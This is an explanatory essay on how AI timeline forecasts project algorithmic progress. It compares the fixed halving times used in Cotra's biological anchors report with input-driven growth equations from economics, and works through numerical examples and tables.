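# Algorithmic progress in AI timelines: fixed halving times or research inputs

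## What is algorithmic progress, and why does a forecast of AI need to project it?

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement in the methods developers use to train AI systems. Better methods let developers train a more capable system with the same amount of computing, or an equally capable one with less. Many people who forecast when AI will reach some milestone treat computing as the main bottleneck. The milestone is often transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. These forecasters estimate how much computing a sufficiently powerful system would need, then when somebody will have that much. Because better algorithms reduce the amount needed, they also have to project how fast algorithms will improve.

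### Computing and what it achieves

Most AI systems today are neural networks, mathematical functions with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples and slightly adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Researchers measure the arithmetic this takes in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP/s, operations per second, instead measures the speed of the hardware.) Researchers usually call this arithmetic "compute", a word that can mean either the calculations or the chips that perform them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

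*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the rule of thumb that training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each word or word fragment of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion words or fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs have grown from about 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to an estimated 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026).

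A FLOP count doesn't measure how well developers use the operations. Anson Ho gives an example in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a primer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with about as much computing as its much older GPT-3, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Some of the gains of the past decade came from new network designs, above all the transformer, which replaced an older design for language called the LSTM. Others came from better training methods. In 2022 researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting the balance cut the computing needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. Better data also helped, perhaps more than anything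 else, which is why Ho prefers the name "software progress", though "algorithmic progress" is still the usual term.

Software efficiency, written A, is how much a unit of training computing achieves with current algorithms, relative to a base year in which A equals 1. When A reaches 10, developers can match a base-year result with a tenth of the FLOP. Multiplying A by the physical computing used in a training run gives effective compute, the amount of computing needed to get the same result with base-year algorithms. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on the speed of AI progress for the foundation Open Philanthropy gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.

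One can describe algorithmic progress as a fall in the computing needed for a given performance or as growth in effective compute, and the two are usually equivalent. If developers can reach the same performance with half of last year's computing, effective compute has doubled in a year, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is an exception. The small model reaches an existing level of capability with little computing, but only because somebody has already trained the large one, and the technique does not by itself let developers reach a higher level.

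A single number for A is also a simplification, because some improvements help more in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained old and new designs at several small scales. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that help more as training runs get bigger.

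### Halving times

The halving time, h, is the time in which the computing needed for a fixed capability falls by half. It equals the doubling time of A. If h stays constant, software efficiency t years after the base year is

A(t) = 2^(t/h)

with h in years as well. A halving time of six months gives A = 4 after one year and A = 16 after two.

Writers on the subject state the same rate in several ways, and the figures can look further apart than they are. To turn a yearly factor into a halving time in months, multiply 12 by the logarithm of 2 and divide by the logarithm of the factor. A tripling of efficiency each year is a halving time of about 7.6 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lines up three published rates, one given as a halving every 8 months and the others as 4× and 3× a year; as halving times they come to 8, 6 and 7½ months. Forecasters also like orders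 of magnitude, or factors of ten, since these add where the factors themselves multiply. A halving time of h years adds 0.301/h orders of magnitude a year. Economists tend to use natural logarithms. When Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a rate of 0.92 log points a year, that is a factor of 2.5, or a halving every nine months. (The main estimate in the pool concerns the computing needed to run a model; the other three concern training.)

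The 8-month figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of its training data. They multiplied both quantities by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication, then found the growth rates that best fitted the data. This gave a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They assumed that the rate was constant and used the data only to estimate its size. The equation has no term for the number of researchers or their funding.

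More recent estimates are mostly higher and no more precise. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain AI, cites a range from 3× to 60× a year. The top of that range matches the figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That paper measures how quickly later models reach an existing level of capability with less training compute. Its figure is equivalent to 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or a halving of the training compute needed every two months. Anson Ho's best guess, in the Epoch AI primer, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× (a halving every twelve months) to 50×.

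### From efficiency to a date

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known forecast built on these quantities. Cotra first estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, using the human brain as a guide. Her central guess is that such a model would perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of human-speed thought. The training requirement also depends on how much the model must learn from and how long it must act before it gets useful feedback. Her median ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on these assumptions. Other anchors widen the range. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report gives a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP for the anchor based on the computing a brain performs on the way to adulthood, and about 10⁴¹ for the one based on all the computing of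 animal evolution. Cotra then projects trends in algorithms (with a fixed halving time of two to three years), the price of computing, and what a developer would spend on one training run. The chance that a transformative model is affordable in a given year is the chance that the requirement has by then fallen below the computing available. The median year is 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

The method needs a projection of A because the brain's side of the comparison does not change from year to year. In a summary posted beneath *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra's announcement of the report, Rohin Shah observes that simply setting a model's compute equal to the brain's would have given the same answer in 1980 as in 2020, as if algorithms had not improved in forty years. Cotra therefore ties her requirement to the algorithms of a particular year, 2020, and it has to be adjusted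 for later algorithmic progress. *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky's lay account of the method, put the cost of training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks at around a million trillion dollars. That is far more than all the wealth in the world, so every date the method produces depends on projecting trends forward.

A simplified case shows how much the rate can matter. Suppose the target is 10³³ FLOP with base-year algorithms and the largest training run in the base year uses 10²⁴, so that effective compute must grow by nine orders of magnitude. Suppose also that physical computing in the largest run grows by 0.4 orders a year, a factor of about 2.5. Orders of magnitude add, so the waiting time is

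years = 9 / (0.4 + 0.301/h)

With a halving time of 2.5 years, algorithms contribute 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, and the crossing comes after about 17 years. With a halving time of 8 months, they contribute 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, slightly more than hardware and money combined, and the crossing comes after about 10.6 years.

| Halving time | Growth of A per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to the target |
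|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 1× | 0 | 22.5 |
| 2.5 years | 1.3× | 0.12 | 17.3 |
| 12 months | 2× | 0.30 | 12.8 |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 0.45 | 10.6 |
| 7.6 months | 3× | 0.48 | 10.3 |
| 6 months | 4× | 0.60 | 9.0 |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 1.00 | 6.4 |
| 2 months | about 60× | 1.76 | 4.2 |

The halving time matters most in forecasts where limits on money and hardware slow the growth of physical computing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the recent growth of the largest training runs at about 4× a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. At that pace, the two halving times in the example give 12.5 and 8.6 years, a gap of only about four years. But spending on a single run cannot keep outgrowing the economy for decades, and if physical computing grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the same halving times would give 28 and 14 years.

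The rate also affects how far an error in the requirement shifts the forecast. Each extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds nearly two years to the wait at the slower rate and about 14 months at the faster one. Cotra's requirement is uncertain enough that the total shift could be large.

### Two ways to project A

These calculations all take h as given and hold it constant. A forecaster can do the same for a whole projection by estimating a halving time from past data and letting A follow 2^(t/h) regardless of what else happens in the model. This is a fixed-trend model, and economists would call A exogenous because it enters the model from outside. An input-driven model makes A endogenous by calculating its growth from research inputs: the people who look for better algorithms, the computing they use for experiments, and AI systems that do part of the work. Davidson's report for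 Open Philanthropy is an example, though its milestone is AI that could perform practically all cognitive tasks.

A fixed trend doesn't explain why the halving time should stay the same when research inputs change. One such input, the headcount of AI laboratories, has grown by roughly 140% a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, by one estimate that Tadepalli cites. A halving time measured over those years reflects that rate of hiring, so a forecaster can't tell from the trend alone what would happen if hiring stopped, or if AI systems took over much of the research. An input-driven model can be used to predict this, but only once the forecaster has settled how much a given increase in research effort improves efficiency and how fast that effort will grow.

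## Why did the 2020 biological anchors report assume a fixed halving time?

In Part 4 of the biological anchors report, which turns the computing requirement into dates, Cotra writes that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component of her forecast. She took a halving time that other researchers had measured on image classifiers, lengthened it based on her judgment, and projected it forward by calendar year. She explains why she lengthened it, but not why she left research inputs out of the projection.

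### From 16 months to two years or more

Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a study from OpenAI. Hernandez and Brown measured how much computing later designs needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For each design, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images it had processed when it matched AlexNet. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less computing than AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and used half as many operations on each pass. The six models that set a record for efficiency, including AlexNet, fit a halving time of about 16 months. Over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet-b0, Moore's law (a rule of thumb for progress in chips) would have given an 11-fold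 gain.

Six data points is a small sample, and the 44-fold figure depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold if its creators had stopped there, which lengthens the halving time by a couple of months. They also could not tell how far the trend applies to other tasks, which is a bigger problem for a forecaster. They found faster improvement in Go, the video game Dota and machine translation.

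The same paper has a longer series for mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem that businesses use for planning. On a benchmark of 1,892 such problems, with hardware held fixed, commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. The head of a company that sells this software designed the benchmark, and Hernandez and Brown point out that he had an incentive to show a lot of progress.

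Cotra's other source was Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covers fields including chess, Go and physics simulation. Grace concluded that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. Much of this estimate rests on judgment. For chess and Go, Grace estimated how much a doubling of hardware improves a program's rating, then credited the rest of the improvement to software. She also advised readers to treat the estimates as optimistic, because people notice the problems that are progressing fast. Cotra relied on Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, who thought Grace's results were consistent with a halving every 13 to 36 months. She did not examine the results in detail herself, since most predate the deep learning boom and they are hard to convert into halving times.

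Cotra then argues that both sets of results probably overstate how fast the compute needed to train a transformative model falls. Image classification and mixed-integer programming are narrow problems with clear benchmarks, and large groups of researchers can work directly on improving the results. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could not work directly on reducing the compute needed to train one. They could only improve substitutes, such as language models, and the improvements might not all carry over. A transformative model may also need several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and motor control. If each of these three took a third of the training compute, a method that halved the compute for vision would cut the total by only a sixth.

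Cotra had no formula for the adjustment. She started from the published halving times and raised them somewhat, to between 2 and 3.5 years. Over seven years, a halving time of 2 years gives an 11-fold efficiency gain and one of 3.5 years gives a 4-fold gain, whereas Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain. The faster rates in Go, Dota and translation could have justified shortening the halving times instead, and she expected that some readers would prefer that.

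### A separate curve for each anchor

Each of Cotra's six anchors has its own halving time. Three assume a neural network on the scale of the brain and differ only in how long it must act before it gets useful feedback. This takes up to about 17 minutes for the short horizon, 12 days for the medium and 32 years for the long. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The lifetime anchor is based on a brain's growth to adulthood, and the evolution anchor is based on animal evolution.

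| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Initial halving time | Most improvement possible | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 2 orders of magnitude | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 2 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 4 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 5 | 10% |

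(The remaining 10% is the chance that none of the anchors is high enough.) The average halving time, weighted by these probabilities, is about 2.4 years.

The anchors that require less compute improve more slowly and have less room to improve. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the AXRP podcast, Cotra said she assumed that methods which already need little compute are closer to the best they can be. This choice affects the early part of the forecast, because a transformative model can only arrive soon if the requirement is low, and Cotra gave the two lowest requirements the smallest gains from better algorithms.

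The ceilings mean that the halving time stays fixed only at first. Each curve is logistic on a log scale, so the requirement falls at a steady rate for a while, then more and more slowly as it nears the limit. The medium-horizon requirement, for example, can fall by at most three orders of magnitude, so its halving time must average at least 3.2 years over the 32 years to Cotra's median date of 2052, although it begins at two. The trend is still fixed in the sense that algorithmic progress depends only on the date. Cotra told Filan that she "basically made up" the ceilings. She also said that they affect the results less than the initial rates do, because they only take full effect after about 2060.

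Cotra also made breakthroughs depend on the calendar year. She put the chance that none of the anchors is high enough at 10% in 2020, falling to 3% by 2100, and spread the difference over the six anchors in proportion to their weights. When Filan asked how much this mattered, she kept the chance at 10%, and the probability of an affordable transformative model by 2100 fell from about 80% to 70%. She could also have changed the anchors' relative weights over time, for instance by making the lifetime anchor more likely as researchers learn more. She didn't because she would have had to invent the numbers, it seemed complicated, and she didn't think it was important.

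### Reasons she gave, and reasons readers might infer

Cotra acknowledged that the evidence was weak. She knew of only two attempts to measure algorithmic progress systematically, had not searched the literature thoroughly, and saw "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment. In the AXRP interview she said algorithmic progress was probably the worst of her three estimates outside the anchors. She explained that she wrote a simulation for the 2020 requirement because she thought it very important to carry that uncertainty through the calculation. For algorithms, hardware prices and spending, she used a spreadsheet with a single figure for each year because it was quick and simple and readers could easily change it.

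These reasons explain why the number is rough and has no range around it, but not why it is independent of research effort. Neither her section on algorithmic progress nor the interview gives a reason for leaving research inputs out. Her forecast also omits the feedback from AI to research, though she had certainly thought about it. Later in the interview, she suggested that developers might agree to trigger safety measures once models become good enough at contributing to AI research, because of the risk of "a runaway feedback loop".

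Cotra may have wanted to treat algorithms the same way as hardware, whose price she also projected with a logistic curve. The price of computing had fallen by twelve orders of magnitude in 75 years, and she assumed it would fall by another six over the next 80. Her initial halving time for hardware prices was 2.5 years, very close to the average for algorithms, though this is probably a coincidence because she derived the two rates from different evidence. Because the forecast runs to 2100, she may also have thought a smooth trend was safer than a guess about how many researchers AI companies would employ.

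I think a better guess starts from what Cotra wanted the model to do. She told Filan that she wanted to find an amount of computing power that would be enough without further discoveries. If researchers had it today, they could work out how to train a transformative model within a few years. On this view, better algorithms bring the date forward, but the forecast doesn't depend on them.

The low and high ends of Cotra's estimate of the training compute required in 2020 were 22 orders of magnitude apart, while her algorithms could improve by five at most, so it made sense to spend most of her effort on the requirement. Algorithmic progress still had a substantial effect on the forecast. When she set it to zero during the interview, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%, and the probability by 2100 fell from about 80% to 60%.

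### Spending changes and the software trend does not

Cotra projects that spending on a single training run will grow from a few million dollars in 2020 to $1 billion by 2025, doubling every several months. It will then double every two years or so until about 2050, when it reaches around a trillion dollars, or 1% of the gross domestic product of the largest economy. After that, it will grow only as fast as the economy.

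In the model, higher spending buys more computing for the final training run but does not speed up algorithmic progress. When Filan asked how sensitive the results were to spending, Cotra tried some alternatives in the spreadsheet. Raising the starting figure from $1 billion to $100 billion increased the probability of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%. Shortening the doubling time of spending from 2.5 years to one raised the probability for 2036 from 20% to 25%. Software efficiency followed the same curve in both cases.

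Developers who spent a hundred times more on training would almost certainly spend more on research too. Cotra assumes that they spend these sums because they believe they have a good chance of building an extraordinary system, and the same belief would give them a reason to hire researchers and run experiments. She estimates that in 2020 a whole project, including experiments and salaries, cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run, and that this ratio would fall to between 2 and 10. But she uses the ratio to work out how much developers can afford to spend on the final run, and doesn't connect the research part of the budget to algorithmic progress.

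Hernandez and Brown, her main source, report that investment in AI through startups, public offerings and mergers rose about fivefold between 2012 and 2018. They think this growth was probably important for sustaining the rate of algorithmic progress they measured. If they are right, a forecaster who extends their 16-month halving time implicitly assumes that research inputs will keep growing in a similar way.

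Cotra's own spending path suggests that they would not. If research budgets followed it, they would grow very fast until 2025, more slowly until 2050, and then barely faster than the economy. Software efficiency might then improve faster than her curves at first and more slowly later. Her curves flatten in the later decades only because of the ceilings, so they would flatten at the same dates even if research budgets kept doubling every year.

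### The objection to single fixed values

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022), AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn changed the model parameters he disagreed with. His best guess for the halving time is 1.3 to 1.6 years, compared with Cotra's 2 to 3.5. He also objects that the model is overconfident because it treats the halving times of algorithms and computing prices as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time".

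This combines two complaints, that a single value leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty about the rate and that a static value cannot represent a changing rate. A forecaster could address the first by using a range of halving times, without making them depend on research.

Adding a range of halving times raises the chance of an early date more than the chance of a late one. In the earlier example with a target of 10³³ FLOP, a halving time of 2.5 years gave a wait of 17.3 years. Shortening the halving time by a year cuts the wait to 15.0 years, while lengthening it by a year raises the wait only to 18.5. Open Philanthropy cared most about early dates, since it wanted to know whether transformative AI by 2036 was at least 10% likely.

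When a reader suggested in 2020 that Cotra use a broad distribution for algorithmic progress, she agreed that this would be the proper technique, that the distribution should be pretty wide, and that it was among the most important directions for future work. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that ranges would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which might have shown how much depended on this one parameter. The retrospective also quotes the blogger Nostalgebraist, who welcomed Cotra's openness about how little time she had spent on algorithms but complained that "she spent time on the wrong things".

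Cotra shortened her forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, more confidence that short-horizon training could be enough, and surprisingly fast progress in AI generally. They did not include a new halving time. In the comments, one reader asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, at least "until R&D acceleration kicks in" (when AI systems begin to speed up research), and mentioned newer data that suggested a doubling time of one year.

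### The case for the simple form in 2020

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it very useful. As the title suggests, he values it for setting rough limits on when transformative AI might arrive. A crude trend can be good enough for that if the forecaster doesn't read too much into the median.

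The evidence available in 2020 also gave some support to a smooth trend. Grace had found that improvements tend to be incremental and fairly smooth over periods of years, and the mixed-integer programming series had kept up its pace for two decades. Hernandez and Brown had measured how fast efficiency grew, but nobody had matched such measurements with the number of researchers or the computing they used for experiments. An input-driven model would have needed an estimate of the returns to research, and Cotra had little to base one on, so she would have replaced one doubtful number with several. With a single halving time, readers who disagreed could at least substitute their own, as Hobbhahn did.

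After finishing the report, Cotra looked for better data. Open Philanthropy funded a researcher to trace the history of important algorithms as far back as 1950 and, where possible, to compare the best known method with the best performance mathematicians have proved possible. For sorting a list, the best known method already reaches that limit, apart from constant factors. Such data could improve the estimates of both the rates and the ceilings, but would not show how either rate depends on research effort.

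Cotra also had reason to think that errors in the rate would have a limited effect. She told Filan that she had made the distribution for the size of a transformative model wide enough that adding or removing ten years of algorithmic progress would not change the overall picture much. Ten years of progress is between 0.9 and 1.5 orders of magnitude at her halving times, but 4.5 orders of magnitude at the 8-month halving time that Ho and colleagues later measured for language models.

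## How do research inputs drive progress in the alternative models?

Input-driven models calculate the growth of software efficiency with an equation from growth economics. Economists had already faced the same choice between assuming a rate of progress and calculating it from inputs, but for technology as a whole. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, the rate of technological progress is set outside the model, much as the rate of algorithmic progress is in Cotra's forecast. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, objected that people improve technology on purpose, largely because they expect to profit from it, so a growth model should calculate technological progress from the effort they put in.

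In Romer's equation, A is the stock of designs invented so far. The number of new designs each year is proportional to the number of researchers (weighted by their education and training) and to A. New designs depend on A because researchers build on earlier work. An engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer of a century ago, because today's engineer can use everything learned since. Any number of people can use a design at once without using it up, and the same is true of a better way to train a neural network.

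If A doubles in Romer's equation, each researcher produces twice as many new designs, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. A fixed number of researchers can therefore keep technology growing at a constant rate forever. Romer admitted that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose this form partly because it was easy to work with and partly because he saw no recent evidence that opportunities for research were running out.

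Romer's equation implies that the growth rate of technology rises with the number of researchers, which would give absurd results for AI. Suppose research input and software efficiency are both initially tripling each year. The halving time would fall from 7.6 months to 2.5 months after one year and to less than a month after two. By then, efficiency would have risen about 3,000-fold, compared with ninefold if it had kept tripling each year. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that Romer's prediction was also inconsistent with the record of industrialised countries, and proposed a modified version of the model. In the modified version, past discoveries help current research less than Romer had assumed (Jones, 1998, *Growth*).

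### The equation and its two exponents

With the modification, the equation is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is the amount by which it is rising per year at a given moment. R is research input, combined into a single quantity. Choosing the right unit for R removes the need for a constant in front. Some models calculate R from its parts. Davidson's model, for example, combines capital, labour and effective compute, using a formula given in its mathematical summary, the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*.

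Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster progress goes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling research input doubles the pace. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted because teams duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 68%. A λ above 1 is also possible and would mean that each person gets more done in a larger field.

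The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder it gets to improve efficiency by a given percentage as efficiency rises. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, describes two effects that pull in opposite directions. Researchers stand on the shoulders of earlier ones, which makes them more productive. But they may also be fishing in a pond with a limited stock, where each catch makes the next fish harder to find. β gives the net result:

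- If β is 0, a 10% improvement always takes the same effort, as in Romer's equation.
- If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries still make researchers more productive in absolute terms, but not by enough to keep up the percentage growth rate.
- If β is 1, a fixed research effort adds the same absolute amount to A every year. Going from 10 to 11 takes as much work as going from 1 to 2, although the first step is a gain of 10% and the second a gain of 100%.
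- If β is above 1, even the absolute steps get harder.

Computer chips have a fairly low β. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reports that the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady rate of about 35% a year from the early 1970s, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. If β had been 0, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too. Jones calculates a β of about 0.2, so each doubling of density required about 15% more research effort than the last. Over about twenty doublings, this accounts for most of the 18-fold increase.

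Whenever β is above 0 and research effort is fixed, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the equation to AI algorithms and call this outcome "fizzling out". To avoid it, developers must keep increasing research input, whether by hiring more people, buying more computing or handing some of the work to AI systems.

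### The steady growth path

If research input grows at a constant rate, efficiency eventually does too. The equation for the growth rate shows what that rate must be:

1. The growth rate of A is R^λ divided by A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow at the same rate.
2. If R grows at a rate g_R, then R^λ grows at λ · g_R.
3. If A grows at a rate g_A, then A^β grows at β · g_A.
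4. Setting the two equal gives λ · g_R = β · g_A, and therefore g_A = (λ/β) · g_R.

On this steady growth path, the halving time is the doubling time of research input divided by r, the returns to research. The returns to research equal λ/β and measure how many times software efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research input. If research input doubles every year, the halving time is 12 months when r is 1 and 6 months when r is 2. The growth rates here are continuous, so a tripling each year is a rate of 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3.

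Efficiency also tends to return to this path after a disturbance. If A grows faster than the path allows, A^β outpaces R^λ, so the fraction shrinks and growth slows. The reverse happens if A grows more slowly. Close to the path, any gap in the growth rate halves in a time equal to the doubling time of research input divided by λ. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat AI progress as always on the path. They take computing for experiments as the only research input, and argue that it has been growing so fast that efficiency returns to the path within months.

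A one-off increase in research input shortens the halving time only temporarily. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, that research input and efficiency are tripling each year, and that developers suddenly double research input, which then continues to triple each year. The halving time drops from 7.6 months to 3.8, but a year later it is back up to 6.3 months, and it keeps rising towards 7.6. Efficiency approaches twice what it would have been, so permanently doubling research input brings each later level of efficiency forward by at most one halving time, or 7.6 months. To shorten the halving time permanently, developers would have to keep research input growing at a faster rate.

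### Why the fixed trend is a special case

The equation predicts a fixed halving time when research input grows at a constant rate and efficiency has settled on the steady path. A forecaster who believes research effort matters can therefore still use a fixed-trend model and get the right answer for years.

The same equation can produce a fixed trend in a second way. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that if λ and β are both 0, research input drops out and A grows at a constant rate. Both versions predict the same straight line on a log scale as long as inputs grow steadily. Their predictions differ only when input growth changes, so we can't tell which is right from a smooth record of falling compute requirements.

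Steady growth also makes it impossible to estimate λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues show that if research input and efficiency have both grown exponentially, the data determine only the ratio r, so the estimate of β depends on the value assumed for λ. For the American economy as a whole, Jones assumes that λ is 1 and gets a β of about 3, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that λ is 3/4 and gets 2.4, which gives roughly the same ratio.

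### Two departures from steady growth

The equation has an exact solution, which Erdil and colleagues derive by moving all the terms in A to one side and adding up the research over time. It is especially simple when λ and β are both 1, because efficiency then equals its starting value plus all the research done since:

A(t) = A(0) + total research input from year 0 to year t

Suppose again that research input and efficiency both start out tripling each year, with efficiency A starting at 1. Research input must start at 1.10 to give that growth rate. If it keeps tripling, efficiency follows the fixed trend, A(t) = 3^t, and rises 243-fold in five years.

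Now suppose that the growth of research input drops to a continuous rate of 25% a year. Developers are still expanding their research, by about 28% each year, but hiring and computing budgets no longer triple. The solution becomes

A(t) = 1 + 4.39 · (e^(0.25t) − 1)

where 4.39 is 1.10 divided by 0.25. After two years, research input has risen to 1.81 and efficiency to 3.85. Dividing one by the other gives a growth rate of 0.47, or a halving time of about 18 months. It continues to lengthen towards 33 months, the time in which research input now doubles.

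In the second case, research continues, but research input stays at its starting level. Efficiency then rises linearly, as A(t) = 1 + 1.10t, and is only 6.5 times its starting value after five years.

| Years | Fixed trend: A | Input growth of 25%: A | Halving time (months) | No input growth: A | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 7.6 | 1 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 13 | 2.1 | 16 |
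| 2 | 9 | 3.9 | 18 | 3.2 | 24 |
| 5 | 243 | 12 | 26 | 6.5 | 49 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 50 | 31 | 12 | 91 |

(Each halving time describes the growth rate at that moment. The fixed trend keeps its halving time of 7.6 months throughout.)

For the first two years, the slowdown and the complete stop give similar results, both far short of the trend, because most of the growth on the trend comes from recent additions to research. When input triples every year, two-thirds of all the research ever done took place in the past year, so efficiency growth slows quickly once the additions stop.

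Slower growth in research input can delay the date by years. In the earlier example with a target of 10³³ FLOP, a constant halving time of 7.6 months gave a wait of 10.3 years. If the growth of research input drops to 25% at the start, the wait is 16.4 years, and if growth stops, it is 19.1 years. These figures probably understate the delay, because whatever made developers cut back on research would likely also slow their spending on training runs.

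The transition can also take a long time. Whitfill and colleagues ignore it because it takes only months when inputs grow rapidly, and they expect it to remain fairly short in the slowdowns they consider. But in the 25% growth case, research input doubles only every 33 months, so the transition takes years. Assuming an immediate jump to the new steady path would predict a 3.5-fold gain over the first five years, while the full equation gives a 12-fold gain.

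### How much depends on β

Both departures assume that λ and β are 1. Other values with the same ratio would fit past steady progress equally well but give different predictions. If both exponents are 0.5, r is still 1, but five years of constant research input bring a 14-fold gain instead of a 6.5-fold one. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and its economic effects, uses a β of 0.32 for software, which would give a gain of about 24-fold. As β approaches 0, the gain approaches the fixed trend's 243-fold gain.

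A forecaster who knows r can therefore work out how a change in research growth will eventually affect progress, but not how soon. When β is low, ideas get harder to find only slowly, so progress can continue for a long time at developers' current level of effort. So β matters too, although most attempts at measurement focus on r.

The form of the equation is also uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers an alternative in which the growth rate of technology depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, and ideas do not get harder to find. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the growth rate would then stay constant, and assuming a fixed halving time would be correct. But if the number of researchers had been tripling every year before that, the growth rate should have risen by a fixed amount each year, and the halving time should have been getting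 shorter.

### What the equation leaves out

In the equation, the same research input always brings the same progress. Romer knew that luck matters in individual projects and over short periods, but thought one could ignore it in a first analysis of a whole economy. Luck is harder to ignore in a single field over a few years. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, improved mostly in small steps between 2013 and 2024, but jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. Erdil and colleagues allow for such jumps by replacing the smooth equation with random processes in which more research effectively makes time run faster. A year with twice the effort then offers more chances of a breakthrough but does not guarantee one.

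The smooth equation also has the odd implication that a breakthrough's relative advantage fades as research input grows. Suppose that λ and β are 1, research input is tripling each year, and a lucky discovery suddenly doubles efficiency. Three years later, efficiency is 28 times its original level, compared with 27 times without the discovery. The advantage almost disappears because, in the equation, any gain in efficiency makes further progress harder. This is reasonable if other researchers would soon have found the same thing, but much less so if the discovery opens up a new line of improvements, as the transformer may have done.

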